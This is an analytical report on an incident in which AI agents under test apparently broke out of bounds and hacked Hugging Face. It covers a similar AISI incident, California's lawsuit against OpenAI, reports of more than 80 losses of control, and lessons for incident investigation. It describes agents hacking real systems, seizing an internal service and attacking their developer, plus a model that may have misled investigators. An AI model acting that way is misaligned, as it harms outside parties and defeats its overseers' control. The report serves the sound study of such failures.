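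AISI sells no models, so commercial competition can't explain its failures, but several of them resembled OpenAI's. Some task instructions wrongly led agents to believe they couldn't succeed without going out of bounds. Nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by its own account, didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

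The comparison weakens the claim that OpenAI's mistakes must have come from a race for customers. It doesn't rule out the race as a cause, because two organisations can make the same mistake for different reasons. AISI also has deadlines, since it tries to find dangers before models reach the public.

AISI handled the alert itself much better than OpenAI did. Its staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour, whereas OpenAI's staff had let their test continue on 27 June. But AISI had a clearer warning, because its team quickly found malicious code on a public website. It could also learn from OpenAI's experience, which had been public for a week.

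Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI says that the settings it used, with internet access on and some safety filters off, were common practice. But the remedies it proposes, from tighter limits on internet access to checking that the tasks can be solved, are familiar, so the whole field may have neglected precautions it already knew about.

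### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his office's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. In the table's terms, he alleges an execution shortfall caused by production pressure.

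The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safety practices. It wants a judge to order changes, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It said it takes misalignment seriously and has worked extensively since the incident to understand and address it, citing the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The incidents elsewhere support OpenAI's claim that other labs face the same challenge. They don't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, since its competitors may have been careless too.

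Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure would be more useful with dates. If many of the incidents came before July and staff had grown used to them, that would be evidence of the normalisation of deviance. If OpenAI instead found most of them afterwards by searching old records, that would show the company had missed them when they happened.

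No court has ruled on any of these claims. Bonta's office says OpenAI hasn't answered the detailed questions the office asked about other incidents. If the case continues, the state may obtain internal messages that show whether anyone proposed stronger safeguards and, if so, why managers turned them down.

### Mistakes to avoid

Hindsight makes the warnings of May and June look clearer than they were. OpenAI published two accounts on the same day. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the shorter account says they "should have". The first claim is obviously true, but the second depends on what the staff could tell at the time, including how many similar alerts they had received and how many of those had been false alarms. Neither account gives those numbers.

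OpenAI could check for hindsight bias by giving experienced responders from another company all of June's alerts, without saying which one mattered, and asking which tests they would have stopped. If most of them would also have let the 27 June test continue, blaming the on-call staff would be unfair, and the company should look at its rules instead. Hindsight is a weaker excuse for the restart on 7 July, because responders knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal service.

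Looking for a single root cause is also a mistake, because several measures might each have prevented the break-in. Suppose monitoring had an 80% chance of preventing it, better escalation 60%, and removing the impossible tasks 50%. These invented figures add up to 190%, so they can't be shares of the blame. If the measures worked independently, using all three would have given a 96% chance of prevention. But they depend on one another, since monitoring achieves little if staff ignore it. An investigator who stops at the first sufficient cause will tend to find one that their own profession knows how to fix.

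Finally, a company's account is evidence, but it may be incomplete even if everything in it is true. OpenAI (2026) announced the incident on 21 July and was still updating its statement eight days later. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that people at first believed only one or two agents were responsible. OpenAI also has mixed incentives. Saying its product safeguards would have caught the problem reassures customers, but also helps anyone arguing that the company was negligent in leaving them off.

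The outside investigation corrects only part of this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at a limited period. That period excluded the first warnings in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The three investigators spent six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They say the report notes every removal that was important to their conclusions. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their editing and redaction decisions.

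The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They checked what they could, but they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

Readers who discussed the report on the forum LessWrong, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, praised the investigators but criticised the terms of the investigation. One wanted a neutral body with the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR itself has called for companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause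 investigations*. In this case, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, almost all of them about the agents, and none covered why OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.
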